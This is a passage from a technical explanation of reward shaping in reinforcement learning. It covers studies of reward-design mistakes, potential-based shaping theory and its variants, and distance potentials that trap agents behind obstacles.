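These mistakes look obvious once the rewards are added up, but designers often skip that step. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience design a reward for a small grid world. The group included 17 PhD students and 7 advanced undergraduates. Each person had about an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, and the designers of the ten best agents received a $10 bonus.

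The grid has food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, and it is hungry again as soon as it stops eating. Its task is to avoid hunger for as many of the episode's 200 steps as possible. The designer sets four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. One correct choice is 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise, and every available algorithm could learn from that reward.

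Even so, 97% of the participants added shaping. Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it did as well as the best policy for the sparse reward. For 53% of the participants, it did worse in at least one arrangement of food and water.

One participant submitted these numbers:

| | Not thirsty | Thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Not hungry | 1.0 | −0.35 |
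| Hungry | 0.3 | −1.0 |

The participant had ranked the four situations from best to worst. Each number looks reasonable by itself, but together they make drinking forever the best policy. The agent can collect 0.3 per step by standing at the water and drinking, while going to eat risks becoming thirsty and having to walk back at −1 per step. Similarly, the best policy for the hovering reward is to wait in cell 9.

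Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants set reward values this way, by judging how good each situation was, while only 30% mentioned how rewards would accumulate over time. One participant noticed that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but still gave that state a reward of 0.5 in the final version. That version worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners but failed when they were in opposite corners, where the trip to the food was longer.

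Overall, 83% of the rewards worked with food and water in adjacent corners, but only 47% did in opposite corners. A designer who tested an easy arrangement could have missed the problem, as in the corridor with the pit. The study covers only one artificial task and gave participants little time, so the percentages may not apply to professional projects. But it does show that people who know how reinforcement learning works can make this mistake even when they have only four numbers to choose.

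Published rewards have similar problems. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and judged that 13 used shaping. They examined 10 papers closely, mostly with the authors' help. Eight of those 10 used shaping, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the task reward or discussed whether it changed the best policy.

Knox and colleagues then compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Anyone would choose the parked car. Of the nine rewards that they could check, seven gave the crash a higher return. These are their estimates for four of the nine, without discounting:

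| What the reward mainly consists of | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress along the route (1 km) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Speed, with −10 for a collision (125 m) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Speed, with −100 for a collision (1 km) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Time penalty, −10 for a collision, +1 for arrival (20 m) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

The first row comes from a paper on the CARLA driving simulator. The main term in its reward function is a hot-cold reward of 1 point per metre of progress along the shortest route. Driving 500 metres adds 500 points, gaining speed adds 3, leaving the lane subtracts 2, and the collision subtracts a tiny fraction of a point.

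The last of the four rows is the only one where crashing scores worse than staying parked, and the only one where the car earns nothing along the way. Even under that reward, a car that crashed on one trip in six would score about as well as one that stayed parked. Under all nine rewards, a car only as safe as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver, by Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, would score at least as well by driving as by staying parked.

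Other rewards in the survey encouraged cars to keep to the centre of the lane, steer straight or stay far from other vehicles. These are usually good habits, but each is sometimes wrong, for example when a car has to swerve around a pedestrian. Knox and colleagues recommend rewarding outcomes instead of ways to achieve them. Another driving simulator, highway-env, takes this approach, according to its *Rewards* documentation page. It does not reward agents for keeping a safe following distance, because they can learn to do so from the risk that the car in front will brake.

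### Tuning by trial and error

Most designers find their rewards by trial and error. They train an agent, watch what it does, adjust the reward and try again. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 practitioners had designed their latest reward this way. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had done the same.

This process probably catches many of the failures described above. A car that drives in circles is easy to notice, and Knox and colleagues found no failure that obvious in the driving papers. They suspect that designers had already seen such behaviour and changed the reward to prevent it.

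Some reward flaws are harder to see. One team rewarded its car in a racing game for staying in the middle of the track, and reported that the car did so even where a faster line was available. A reward that favours crashing over staying parked may cause no visible trouble as long as the car can learn to avoid crashes, since arriving safely earns more than either. The flaw matters when the car can't drive safely and should stop.

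A reward tuned for one discount factor may also work poorly with another. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 versions of the hunger reward with Q-learning, first with γ = 0.99 and then with γ = 0.8, and ranked them by how well the agents did during training. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. However, an agent can do poorly during training either because it learns slowly or because the reward favors the wrong behavior, so the rankings don't show how often the best policy itself changed.

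### Would better scaling solve the problem?

These designers might have avoided the problem with a larger reward for success or smaller rewards along the way. Parr raises this possibility for the bicycle but calls it tricky in practice. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* warns that naive shaping rewards can conflict with the desired behaviour unless the designer tunes them properly.

The corridor thresholds show how far scaling can go. The table gives the smallest goal reward that makes the best policy go to the goal, assuming that the distance rewards keep the sizes used above:

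| Failure | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Circling | 8.7 | 48.7 |
| Hovering | 17 | 89 |
| Quitting early, goal 10 cells away | 63 | 48 |
| Quitting early, goal 100 cells away | about 257,000 | about 9,900 |

The reply is correct for the 10-cell corridor, where a goal reward of 100 is enough in every case. The designer could also leave the goal reward at 1 and make the distance reward 100 times smaller, since only the ratio between them matters.

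But the right ratio depends on the discount factor. Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 makes the circling and hovering thresholds more than five times as high, because the agent gives more weight to the rewards it could collect later by staying. Both thresholds grow without limit as γ approaches 1. Raising γ also makes the agent less likely to quit early, because it gives more weight to the distant goal reward. Raising γ for a long task may therefore stop an agent from quitting early but cause it to circle or hover.

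The ratio also depends on the length of the task. In the 100-cell corridor with γ = 0.95, the threshold is so high because the goal reward for an agent in cell 0 has a weight of about 0.006, while the penalties for the walk add up to about 1,600. With the CARLA reward, the collision penalty needed also depends on route length. A penalty of 600 would make crashing halfway along a 1-kilometre route worse than staying parked. On a 2-kilometre route, the car would earn about 1,000 points before crashing halfway, so the same penalty would be too small.

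An extreme ratio of goal reward to distance reward can also undo the gain in learning speed, because noise can hide a very small distance reward, and a very large goal reward can make training unstable.

A goal reward has no effect until the agent has received it, even if the reward is well above the threshold. Before then, going back and forth may be the best thing the agent has tried, and the agent may be slow to try anything else.

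Scaling can therefore work when the designer knows the discount factor, the longest route and every way an episode can end. A designer can work these out for a small simulated task, but for a large one it is often easier to change the form of the reward so that its exact size matters less.

One fix is to multiply the reward terms instead of adding them. *Exploring the RL problem*, a tutorial for the robot simulator Isaac Sim, trains a small wheeled robot to drive in a commanded direction. The tutorial first adds a reward for driving forward to a reward for facing the right way, so the robot can get either reward without the other, whatever their weights. It then multiplies the two terms, so the robot is rewarded for driving forward only when it faces roughly the right way.

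The robots trained faster with the new reward, but they learned to drive in reverse when the command pointed behind them. Driving backward makes the first term negative and facing away from the commanded direction makes the second negative, so their product is positive. According to the tutorial, this may be acceptable for the task. The product measures speed in the commanded direction, so it is a form of hot-cold reward, and the robots were making real progress. If the designer also cares which way the robot faces, the reward has to include that separately.

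The simplest change to a distance reward is to penalise steps away from the goal. In the corridor, the ordinary hot-cold reward does this and prevents all three failures for any positive G. A lap loses 0.05, waiting earns nothing, and walking to the goal earns more than ending in the pit, which earns zero. This isn't always enough. The CARLA reward also penalises moving away from the destination, but a car that crashes halfway keeps the reward for its first 500 metres. Under potential-based shaping, as Wiewiora notes, an agent can't gain a net benefit by cycling through a sequence of states. If the final step is handled correctly, the shaping also adds the same total to every episode from a given start, so it gives a crash no advantage over staying parked.

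## The distance reward that keeps the best policy unchanged

In 1999 Ng and colleagues described a kind of shaping reward that can't change which policies are best, however large the designer makes it. The designer starts by giving each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*. For a distance reward, the usual potential is minus the distance to the goal. A move from state s to state s′ then earns

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

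where γ is the discount factor that the agent uses in its return. This is *potential-based shaping*. With minus the distance as the potential, a step from distance d to distance d′ earns d − γd′. The plain hot-cold reward is d − d′, so the only difference is the γ.

### Why the rewards cancel

Over three steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

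The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear twice, with opposite signs and equal weights, so they cancel. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives the general formula for an episode of N steps:

shaped return = task return + γᴺΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Here sₙ is the last state of the episode. If its potential is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The same is true of an episode that never ends, because γᴺ approaches zero as N grows when γ is below 1. The agent cannot choose its starting state, so shaping adds the same amount to its return whatever it does.

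A proof that Klassen sets out reaches the same conclusion through the Q-function, and it also covers actions with random outcomes. The Q-function of the best policy satisfies the *Bellman equation*. This equation says that an action is worth the reward it earns now plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states:

Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

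The proof subtracts Φ(s) from both sides, then adds and subtracts γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = average of [ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

The first three terms in the brackets are the shaped reward, so Q − Φ satisfies the Bellman equation for the shaped task. That equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so Q − Φ is the shaped task's Q-function. Shaping shifts the values of all the actions in a state by the same amount, so the best action does not change.

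In cell 5 of the 10-cell corridor, where the potential is −5, shaping adds 5 to the value of each action. With γ = 0.9, the value of stepping right rises from 0.66 to 5.66, staying put from 0.59 to 5.59, and stepping left from 0.53 to 5.53.

Klassen adds that the identity holds for every policy, not just the best one. A policy whose shaped return is 0.01 below the maximum is therefore also 0.01 below the maximum on the original task. This matters because learning algorithms usually stop at a policy that is only nearly optimal.

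### The agent behind a wall

The plain hot-cold reward can be rewritten as

d − d′ = (d − γd′) − (1 − γ)d′

A reward equal to the decrease in distance to the goal is the same as potential-based shaping plus a penalty of (1 − γ) times the new distance. The penalty disappears at γ = 1. At γ = 0.99, an agent 10 metres from its goal loses 0.1 per step, ten times the explicit time penalty in the Habitat reward.

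No other potential would make the plain version fit the formula when γ is below 1. Standing still earns nothing under the hot-cold reward, so (γ − 1)Φ(s) would have to be zero in every state where the agent can stand still. Φ would then be zero in all of those states, and so would the shaping reward for moving between them.

The penalty can change the best policy. Suppose an agent is at a straight-line distance of 2 from its goal, with a wall in between. The detour around the wall takes 10 steps and passes through distances 3, 4, 5, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The goal reward is 1, γ is 0.9, and the designer has multiplied the distance reward by 2. The agent can take the detour or stay where it is forever.

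Under the plain hot-cold reward, the detour has four steps away from the goal, each penalized by 2, followed by six steps closer, each rewarded with 2. Without discounting, these would add up to a gain of 4. With discounting, the earlier steps carry more weight, and the penalties come first. The weights add up to 3.44 for the four steps away and 3.07 for the six steps closer, so the shaping total is 2 × (3.07 − 3.44), or about −0.73.

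Under potential-based shaping, the potential is −4 at the start and 0 at the goal, so an agent that takes the detour earns 4 from shaping. With γ = 0.9, an agent that stays at the start earns −4γ + 4 = 0.4 on every step, for a discounted total of 0.4 / (1 − 0.9) = 4 as well.

| | Plain hot-cold | Potential-based |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping rewards for the detour | −0.73 | 4 |
| Goal reward after discounting | 0.39 | 0.39 |
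| Total for the detour | −0.34 | 4.39 |
| Total for staying put | 0 | 4 |

The best policy under the plain hot-cold reward is to stand behind the wall, but under the potential-based reward it is to walk around it. Walking around beats staying put by 0.39, the same margin as with no shaping.

The plain reward works here in some settings. If the designer had not doubled it, the detour would be worth 0.02 and would narrowly win. The detour would also win with the doubled reward at γ = 0.95. A designer who uses the plain version has to check the combination of weight and γ, whereas the potential-based version works with any weight and any γ below 1.

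### Is it the only safe form?

Ng and colleagues also proved that if a shaping reward is not potential-based, there is some task for which every policy that is best with the shaping is suboptimal without it.

The proof constructs such a task. A reward that doesn't fit the formula must, in some situation, favour one course of action over another by an amount that potentials can't account for. The proof then uses a task reward that favours the other course by a smaller amount, so the shaping outweighs it. This happens in the wall example, where the plain hot-cold reward favours staying put by 0.73 and the goal reward favours the detour by only 0.39.

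*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* states the converse with a condition: other shaping rewards may lead to worse policies unless the designer knows more about the task. *Reward Shaping*, a chapter of online notes on the theory, calls it a partial converse for a similar reason, because the proof only works if we can choose how actions lead from one state to another. In the open corridor, for instance, walking straight to the goal is the best policy with or without the plain hot-cold reward, but a designer can't check this in advance for a robot that will work in unfamiliar buildings, as they could if they knew the whole map.

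In the first half of the result, Ng and colleagues re-established a transformation that Porteus had published in 1975, according to the same notes.

### The last step of an episode

The cancellation depends on the last state having a potential of zero. Grześ gives an example with nonzero final potentials, in which an agent in a state with a potential of 0 can enter either of two final states. The first has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent earns 1000γ in total for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second, so it prefers the state with no task reward whenever γ is above about 0.1.

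Grześ first proposed giving no shaping reward for the final step. That doesn't solve the problem, because a difference in potential between the states just before the two endings can mislead the agent in the same way. He later kept the formula for the final step but set the final state's potential to zero. This applies wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit. A state where one episode ran out of time can keep its ordinary potential in episodes that continue past it.

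When the potential is minus the distance to the goal, it is already zero at the goal, so designers can overlook the rule until an episode ends somewhere else. In the CARLA example, a car that crashed halfway along its 1-kilometre route kept 500 points. Suppose instead that the potential is the number of metres covered, with no discounting. The crash takes the potential from 500 to 0, so the car loses the 500 points and its shaping rewards add up to zero, the same as a parked car's. A car that arrives safely loses its 1,000 points in the same way, so the reason to arrive has to come entirely from the task reward.

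If the potential is minus the metres remaining, these final rewards change sign. The crash now adds 500 points, and every episode ends with a shaping total of 1,000, even if the car stays parked until time runs out. Policies therefore compare as they did before. But the learning algorithm receives 500 points right after the crash, and that reward alone doesn't show that the shaping total would have been the same without the crash.

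### Rewards for standing still

The theorem covers which policy is best, not how soon a learning algorithm will find it. Behind the wall, the potential-based reward is 0.4 for standing still and −1.4 for the first step of the detour. An agent whose estimates all start at zero may try standing still first. Its estimate for that action then rises above zero, so an agent that always picks the action with the highest estimate will repeat it. The estimate climbs toward 4, and without occasional random actions the agent never discovers that the detour is worth 4.39.

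This is consistent with the claim that the agent can't gain by going round in circles or waiting. Waiting one step earns 0.4 but delays a future worth 4.39, which reduces that future's value by 0.44. An agent that had learned the value of the detour would therefore leave at once. The untrained agent receives the 0.4 but has not yet learned how much it loses through the delay.

The effect grows with distance. In the 100-cell corridor with γ = 0.9, an agent 50 cells from the goal earns 5.9 for a step closer, 5.0 for standing still and 4.1 for a step away. These rewards rank the actions correctly, but the agent has to try all three to learn the ranking. Under the plain hot-cold reward, it could tell which way to go from the sign of the reward alone.

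### The same as different starting estimates

Wiewiora's theorem shows that potential-based shaping has the same effect on Q-learning updates as adding each state's potential to the starting estimates for its actions. It compares an agent that receives the shaping rewards with one that receives only the task reward but starts with the potentials added. If the two agents have the same experiences, every update changes their estimates by the same amount.

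To see why, suppose the shaped agent in the wall example starts with estimates of zero. When it stands still once, it receives 0.4 more than it expected, so its error is +0.4. The unshaped agent starts with an estimate of −4 in that state. When it stands still, it receives no reward and stays in a state whose best estimate is −4, or −3.6 after one step of discounting. That is 0.4 higher than its starting estimate, so its error is also +0.4. Wiewiora proves by induction that the errors match at every later update too.

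The two agents also behave alike if they choose actions by comparing estimates within a state, because adding the same number to every estimate leaves the differences between them unchanged. Nearly all the usual rules for choosing actions work this way, including the common one of usually taking the action with the highest estimate and otherwise taking a random one. Wiewiora extends the result to several related algorithms.

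With enough experience of every action, Q-learning reaches the same values whatever estimates it starts from, so the potential can't affect the final result. But pessimistic starting estimates discourage exploration, and Wiewiora warns that they can make the agent take exponentially long to reach the goal for the first time. A badly chosen potential can therefore make learning much slower than it would be without shaping.

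For a small task, Wiewiora recommends skipping the shaping rewards and writing the potentials straight into the table of estimates. This is harder with a neural network, which computes its estimates from many shared parameters, so potential-based rewards are still useful there.

### Shifting the potential

Adding a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones preserves the designer's preferences between those states but changes which rewards are positive. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, work out how to choose the constant. If every action's value estimate starts at Q₀, the first try of an action raises its estimate only if the shaped reward is more than (1 − γ)Q₀. Ideally, steps toward the goal earn more than this threshold, steps away earn less, and standing still earns no more than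 the threshold.

Behind the wall, with Q₀ = 0, the threshold is 0, and standing still fails the test because it earns 0.4. Adding 12 to every potential except the goal's lowers each ordinary reward by 1.2. Standing still then earns −0.8, and each step closer to the goal still earns at least 1, except the last. The agent enters the goal from a state with a potential of 10, and the goal's potential has to stay at zero, so even with the goal reward of 1, that step earns −9. The detour is still the best policy by 0.39, but when an agent first reaches the goal, the large negative reward will make that step look like a bad one.

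Müller and Kudenko show that the potentials must be small as well as positive. With a goal reward of 1, no step penalty and Q₀ = 0, each potential must be between 0 and 1 for entering the goal to look attractive. In the wall example, a potential of (7 − d)/7 meets every condition. Standing still at distance 2 gives a reward of −0.07, every step closer gives at least 0.05, every step away gives a negative reward, and entering the goal gives 0.14.

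On longer routes, no shift gives every step a reward with the right sign. If the potential in the 100-cell corridor is the number of the cell, a step right from cell k earns 0.9 − 0.1k at γ = 0.9. From cell 10 onward, this reward is negative, so the agent is penalized for progress. Müller and Kudenko reduce this problem by making the potential grow exponentially. The smallest improvement that earns a positive reward is then the same everywhere, provided the shift is also right. With their settings of γ = 0.95 and a base of 32, this improvement is about 1.5% of the potential's original range.

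To choose the shift, they set

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

where r is the task reward for an ordinary step, and add b/(γ − 1) to each non-final potential. This changes every ordinary shaping reward by b. They tested the rule in a grid where the agent had 250 steps to get from one corner to the other, starting its estimates at −1, 0 or 1. With a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, only the shift that matched the starting estimates led to the shortest route within 250,000 training steps. The potential was an ideal guide in this grid, so a mismatch of a few hundredths in the rewards was enough to waste it.

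With a task reward of −1 per step, the results were less reliable. The rule then lowers the potentials by about 20, so the zero potential at the end of an episode gives the agent a bonus of about that size whenever time runs out. Some runs kept returning to a cell where an earlier episode had timed out. Runs with the right shift either learned very fast or failed to learn the route within the limit.

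Müller and Kudenko also tried two standard control tasks with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb out of a valley, and it loses 1 point per step until it does. With the car's speed as the potential, the agent solved the task reliably only with shifts of b = 0 and b = 1, and it did best with b = 1, as the rule predicts for a step reward of −1. In Cart Pole, the agent earns 1 point for each step it keeps a pole balanced. There, agents with shifts of zero or below did better than an unshaped agent, while positive shifts ruined learning.

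### The agent's own estimates as the potential

The ideal potential is the value function of the best policy, because every best action then has a shaped value of zero and every other action has a negative one. But the designer would need to know the values that the agent has to learn, as with Laud's opportunity value.

*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) uses the agent's current estimates instead. At each point in training, the potential of a state is η times the highest estimate for any action in that state, where η is a constant the designer chooses. The designer needs no distance measure, and the change takes one line of code.

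This potential changes as the agent learns, so the original proof doesn't cover it. Adamczyk and colleagues prove that, for tasks small enough to store in a table, the estimates still converge when η is between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). The potential converges to η/(1 + η) times the true value function, and the best policy is unchanged. They also show that no fixed potential would produce the same updates, so Wiewiora's equivalence does not apply.

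Their main experiments use values of η far outside the range of the proof. At γ = 0.99, the upper limit for η is about 0.005, but the best overall setting in 40 Atari games was about 2, or 400 times as high. After 10 million steps, shaping had raised the median score from 45% to 60% of the human level. It improved the score by more than 10% in 21 of the games and hurt performance in 6. These counts somewhat overstate the benefit, because Adamczyk and colleagues picked the best of six values of η for each game and compared it with a single unshaped setting.

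The method also can't replace a distance reward when the hard part is reaching the goal for the first time. If all the estimates start at zero and the agent has never reached its goal, the potentials are all zero too, and the agent gets no guidance. The method can only speed up learning after the first success, as the value of the goal spreads back through the estimates.

### Bonuses that depend on the past

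A fixed potential depends only on the agent's current state, but many designers want to reward things that depend on what the agent has done before, such as visiting a place for the first time. Researchers call such bonuses *intrinsic motivation*. These bonuses carry the same risks as other shaping rewards. For example, an agent that earns a bonus for seeing things it can't predict may stay in front of a television showing random images.

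*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) converts almost any such bonus into a form that leaves the best policies unchanged. The agent receives its bonuses as usual until the last step of the episode. The reward at that step then subtracts them all, each scaled up to offset the discounting since the agent received it. The only condition is that a bonus must not depend on the agent's later actions.

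The method also works for the plain hot-cold reward. Behind the wall, the rewards for the first nine steps of the detour add up to −1.50 after discounting. The tenth step has a weight of 0.39, so we replace its hot-cold reward with 1.50 / 0.39, or about 3.9, to cancel the −1.50. Shaping then adds nothing to the detour's total, and the agent should walk round the wall to reach the goal.

Forbes and colleagues deliberately wait until the end of the episode to take back the bonuses. An agent learns quickly from immediate bonuses and slowly from a correction many steps later, so for a while it acts as if the bonuses won't be taken back. The drawback is that the agent also learns at first that states near the end of an episode are bad, and has to unlearn this. A second version reduces this effect by subtracting the average bonus from each one. A more general version can take back the bonuses throughout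 the episode, as long as it takes back each one exactly once and never before it is given. Taking back every bonus immediately would leave no shaping.

In two small grid tasks, these conversions kept agents from settling on inferior policies, and some also sped up training. Forbes and colleagues report that an earlier method for converting arbitrary rewards, from 2015, was flawed because it protected only the first action of an episode, as Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022. Behboudian and colleagues instead fade the shaping reward to zero during training. This restores the original task by the end, but the designer has to decide how long the agent needs help.

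In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025) let the potential depend on everything the agent has experienced since training began. They treat learning itself as a task, in which the state includes all of that experience and a policy is a learning algorithm. For this task, they prove a counterpart of both halves of the 1999 theorem. A shaping reward is guaranteed to preserve the best learning algorithms if and only if it is potential-based in this wider sense.

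A designer usually cares more about the policy that training produces. Lidayan and colleagues prove a second theorem for this case, which covers potentials that never decrease and have an upper bound. Such a potential must eventually almost stop rising, and after that it gives any policy at most a negligible advantage. The best policy for the shaped reward then becomes arbitrarily close to the best policy for the task.

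They tested this on Mountain Car with three rewards based on how far the car was from the bottom of the valley:

| Shaping reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Current displacement, paid on every step | The car climbed higher early on, then learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting |
| Potential-based, with current displacement as the potential | No exploit, but no help with learning |
| Potential-based, with the greatest displacement so far in training as the potential (smoothed) | The car learned to reach the goal sooner, with no exploit |

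Lidayan and colleagues suggest that the ordinary potential-based reward failed because it penalized the car for rolling back, which the car must do to gain speed. The third reward never penalizes this because it depends on the car's record, which can't fall. It resembles the furniture-moving reward in *GridToPix*, which was given only for getting closer than at any earlier point in the episode. But the car's record carries over between episodes, so the car can't earn the same bonus again in a later one.

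The second result is weaker evidence against ordinary potentials than it looks. Müller and Kudenko made a speed-based potential work in the same valley, though with a different learning algorithm. The car speeds up as it rolls back down, so their potential rewards a movement that a displacement-based potential penalizes. Lidayan and colleagues may have shown only that one potential fails, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that every potential will help.

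### Giving up the guarantee for speed

Because the intermediate potentials cancel, potential-based shaping adds the same amount to the return of every action in a state, so an algorithm that compared only complete returns would learn nothing from it. Shaping helps because learning algorithms act on their estimates of returns before those estimates are complete.

*Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks* (Schubert, Oguz and Toussaint, 2021) illustrates this with an agent that has to walk right to a flag and grab it. Early in training, its policy is to walk right and never grab the flag. With potential-based shaping, the bonus for reaching the flag cancels out over the episode, so walking right looks no better than walking left. That is correct for the current policy, which earns nothing either way, but it doesn't help the agent improve. A reward of 0.5 for every step at the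 flag doesn't cancel, so walking right looks better from the start.

Schubert and colleagues therefore relax the requirement that the best policy stay unchanged. With their *final-volume-preserving* shaping, an agent following the best policy for the shaped reward may take a different route, but it must end up, and stay, among the states where the best policy for the task would end up.

In the simplest version, the agent earns 1 for every step it spends at the goal, and episodes continue after it arrives. Everywhere else, the designer can give any reward up to some limit Δ below 1. The guarantee holds if the discount factor is high enough. For an agent that can be at the goal within t steps, it must satisfy

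γ > Δ^(1/(t − 1))

This version would also work behind the wall if the discount factor γ were high enough. Suppose the agent earns 0.5 per step at distance 2, nothing during the detour, and 1 per step at the goal. With t = 10 and Δ = 0.5, γ has to be above 0.926. At γ = 0.9, staying put is worth 5 and the detour 3.9, so the agent stays. At γ = 0.95, staying put is worth 10 and the detour 12.6, so it takes the detour. The designer again has to know the length of the longest detour, which is unnecessary with potential-based shaping. If the agent can reach the goal by steps that each raise its reward, γ doesn't have to meet this condition.

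In their robot experiments, Schubert and colleagues gave the agent an approximate plan and rewarded it for being close to the plan and far along it. In one task, a simulated arm had to push a box across a table, with one movement in ten replaced by a random one. After about 300 episodes, some of the agents with the relaxed shaping succeeded consistently, but none of the agents with potential-based shaping or without shaping did.

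Schubert and colleagues argue that many robots don't need strict optimality, since any reasonable route to the right place will do. That is plausible for pushing a box, but the relaxed guarantee is unsuitable for tasks where the route matters. It covers only where the agent ends up, so a robot could satisfy it even after knocking over everything else on the table along the way.

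## When the distance measure points into a dead end

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but the agent still has to find that policy. When the distance measure ignores obstacles, the shaping rewards can lead the agent to a spot where they discourage every useful move because it increases the measured distance. The agent may still be stuck there when training ends.

### Stuck behind the wall

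In the wall example, the potential comes from straight-line distance. Standing still earns 0.4 and the first step of the 10-step detour earns −1.4, so an agent that chooses actions by immediate reward stays where it is.

Looking a few steps ahead doesn't help. The intermediate potentials cancel, so the detour looks better than waiting only once it has brought the agent closer to the goal than it was at the start, which happens on the ninth step. In Laud and DeJong's terms, the reward horizon is 9. The sparse reward alone has a horizon of 10, so shaping reduces the lookahead the agent needs by one step.

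Occasional random moves don't help much either. Suppose the agent can go forward, go back or stay, and picks one of these at random on one step in ten. On the outward part of the detour, turning back always earns the highest immediate reward, so the agent gets past it only by randomly choosing to go forward four times in a row. The chance of that is (1/30)⁴, or 1 in 810,000.

Researchers call a policy like standing behind the wall a *local optimum*, meaning that no small change improves it although a much better policy exists. Under potential-based shaping, it looks like one only while the agent's estimates are wrong. Stepping back and returning earns −1.4 + 0.9 × 2.4 = 0.76, and waiting for two steps earns the same, 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.76. An agent that has learned the value of returning therefore has no reason to prefer either until it finds the goal, so it wanders at random, as it would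 with the sparse reward alone.

With other distance rewards, the agent really does lose reward. For example, if it receives minus its final distance from the goal at the end of each episode, it earns less by finishing further away, however accurate its estimates are.

Measuring distance along the shortest walkable route removes the dead end. The potential at the start changes from −4 to −20. The first step of the detour then earns 3.8, staying put earns 2, and a step the wrong way earns 0.2. From any state, the next step along the route earns 1.8 more than staying put, so the horizon is 1.

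### The ring and the key

Obstacles other than walls can also create dead ends. In *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) discuss a robot arm that has to put a ring on a peg. If its reward depends on the distance from the ring to the bottom of the peg, the arm learns to put the ring down beside the peg and never learns to lift the ring over the top.

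Florensa and colleagues trained a simulated seven-jointed arm on this task and on a harder one with a key. In the ring task, the arm has to slide a tight-fitting ring down a 15 cm peg to within 3 cm of the bottom. In the key task, it has to insert the key, turn it 90 degrees clockwise, push it forward and turn it back. With a sparse reward and ordinary training, the arm succeeded from about 10% of starting positions in the ring task and 2% in the key task, mostly those where the task was nearly done.

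To solve this, they first trained the arm from positions right next to the goal, then moved the starting positions outward as it improved. This worked with the sparse reward alone. They then added a penalty for distance from the goal, expecting it to help. The learning curve hardly changed for the ring but became much worse for the key.

According to Florensa and colleagues, the distance penalty is unnecessary near the goal, where the arm can learn from the sparse reward, and misleading further away, where it pulls the arm toward a local optimum. That explains the result on the key task, but it is surprising that the penalty did so little harm on the ring task, since placing the ring beside the peg is their own example of a dead end. The order of training may have limited the harm. By the time the arm starts with the ring beside the peg, it has already learned to slide the ring down from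 the top. The key task used the same order, but there the arm has to turn the key away from its final orientation and later turn it back.

### Straight line against shortest path

The 1999 grid world had no walls, so Manhattan distance equalled the length of the shortest path, and Ng and colleagues could safely use it. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) compared straight-line and shortest-path distance in small grids with obstacles. They used exact potential-based shaping for both, so only the distance measure differed.

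In their main task, a line of lava with one opening separates the start from the goal. Stepping into the lava ends the episode with no task reward. The map changes every episode, and the agent sees only the 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells around it. They trained the agent with PPO, a common algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, and ran each condition ten times.

The agents with the shortest-path potential learned faster than the unshaped agents and those with the straight-line potential, whichever view they had. The straight-line potential made no detectable difference compared with no shaping. After correction for multiple comparisons, the p-values for the shortest-path advantage ranged from 0.007 to 0.0499, so the weakest result only just passes the usual 0.05 threshold.

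The straight-line potential also caused more than twice as many deaths in the lava early in training, partly because final states must have a potential of zero. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava raises the straight-line potential from about −0.5 to 0 and earns a reward of about 0.5, while the best step toward the goal earns about 0.12. Dying is still never the best policy, but an untrained agent has not learned this. The shortest-path potential has the same flaw, but the straight-line potential may do more damage because it also rewards the agent for walking up to the lava when the opening is somewhere else.

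In a version with a wall instead of lava, some agents with the smaller view got stuck in loops and never learned the task, even with the shortest-path potential. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the positive reward for standing still caused the loops, so they shifted the potential to penalize standing still. The loops continued, and their cause is still unclear.

Most other evidence for shortest-path distance comes from rewards that are not exactly potential-based. Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite a 2026 drone experiment in which the success rate at the highest speed was 0% with straight-line distance and 43.75% with shortest-path distance.

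In *Bridging Deep Reinforcement Learning and Motion Planning for Model-Free Navigation*, Luo and Cai (2025) report an even larger gap. They covered each environment with a graph of collision-free routes and computed the path length from every point on the graph to the goal. The agent earned a reward whenever it got closer to the goal along the graph than at any earlier point in the episode. One environment was a maze of 4 × 4 × 4 rooms, with a single passage from each floor to the next.

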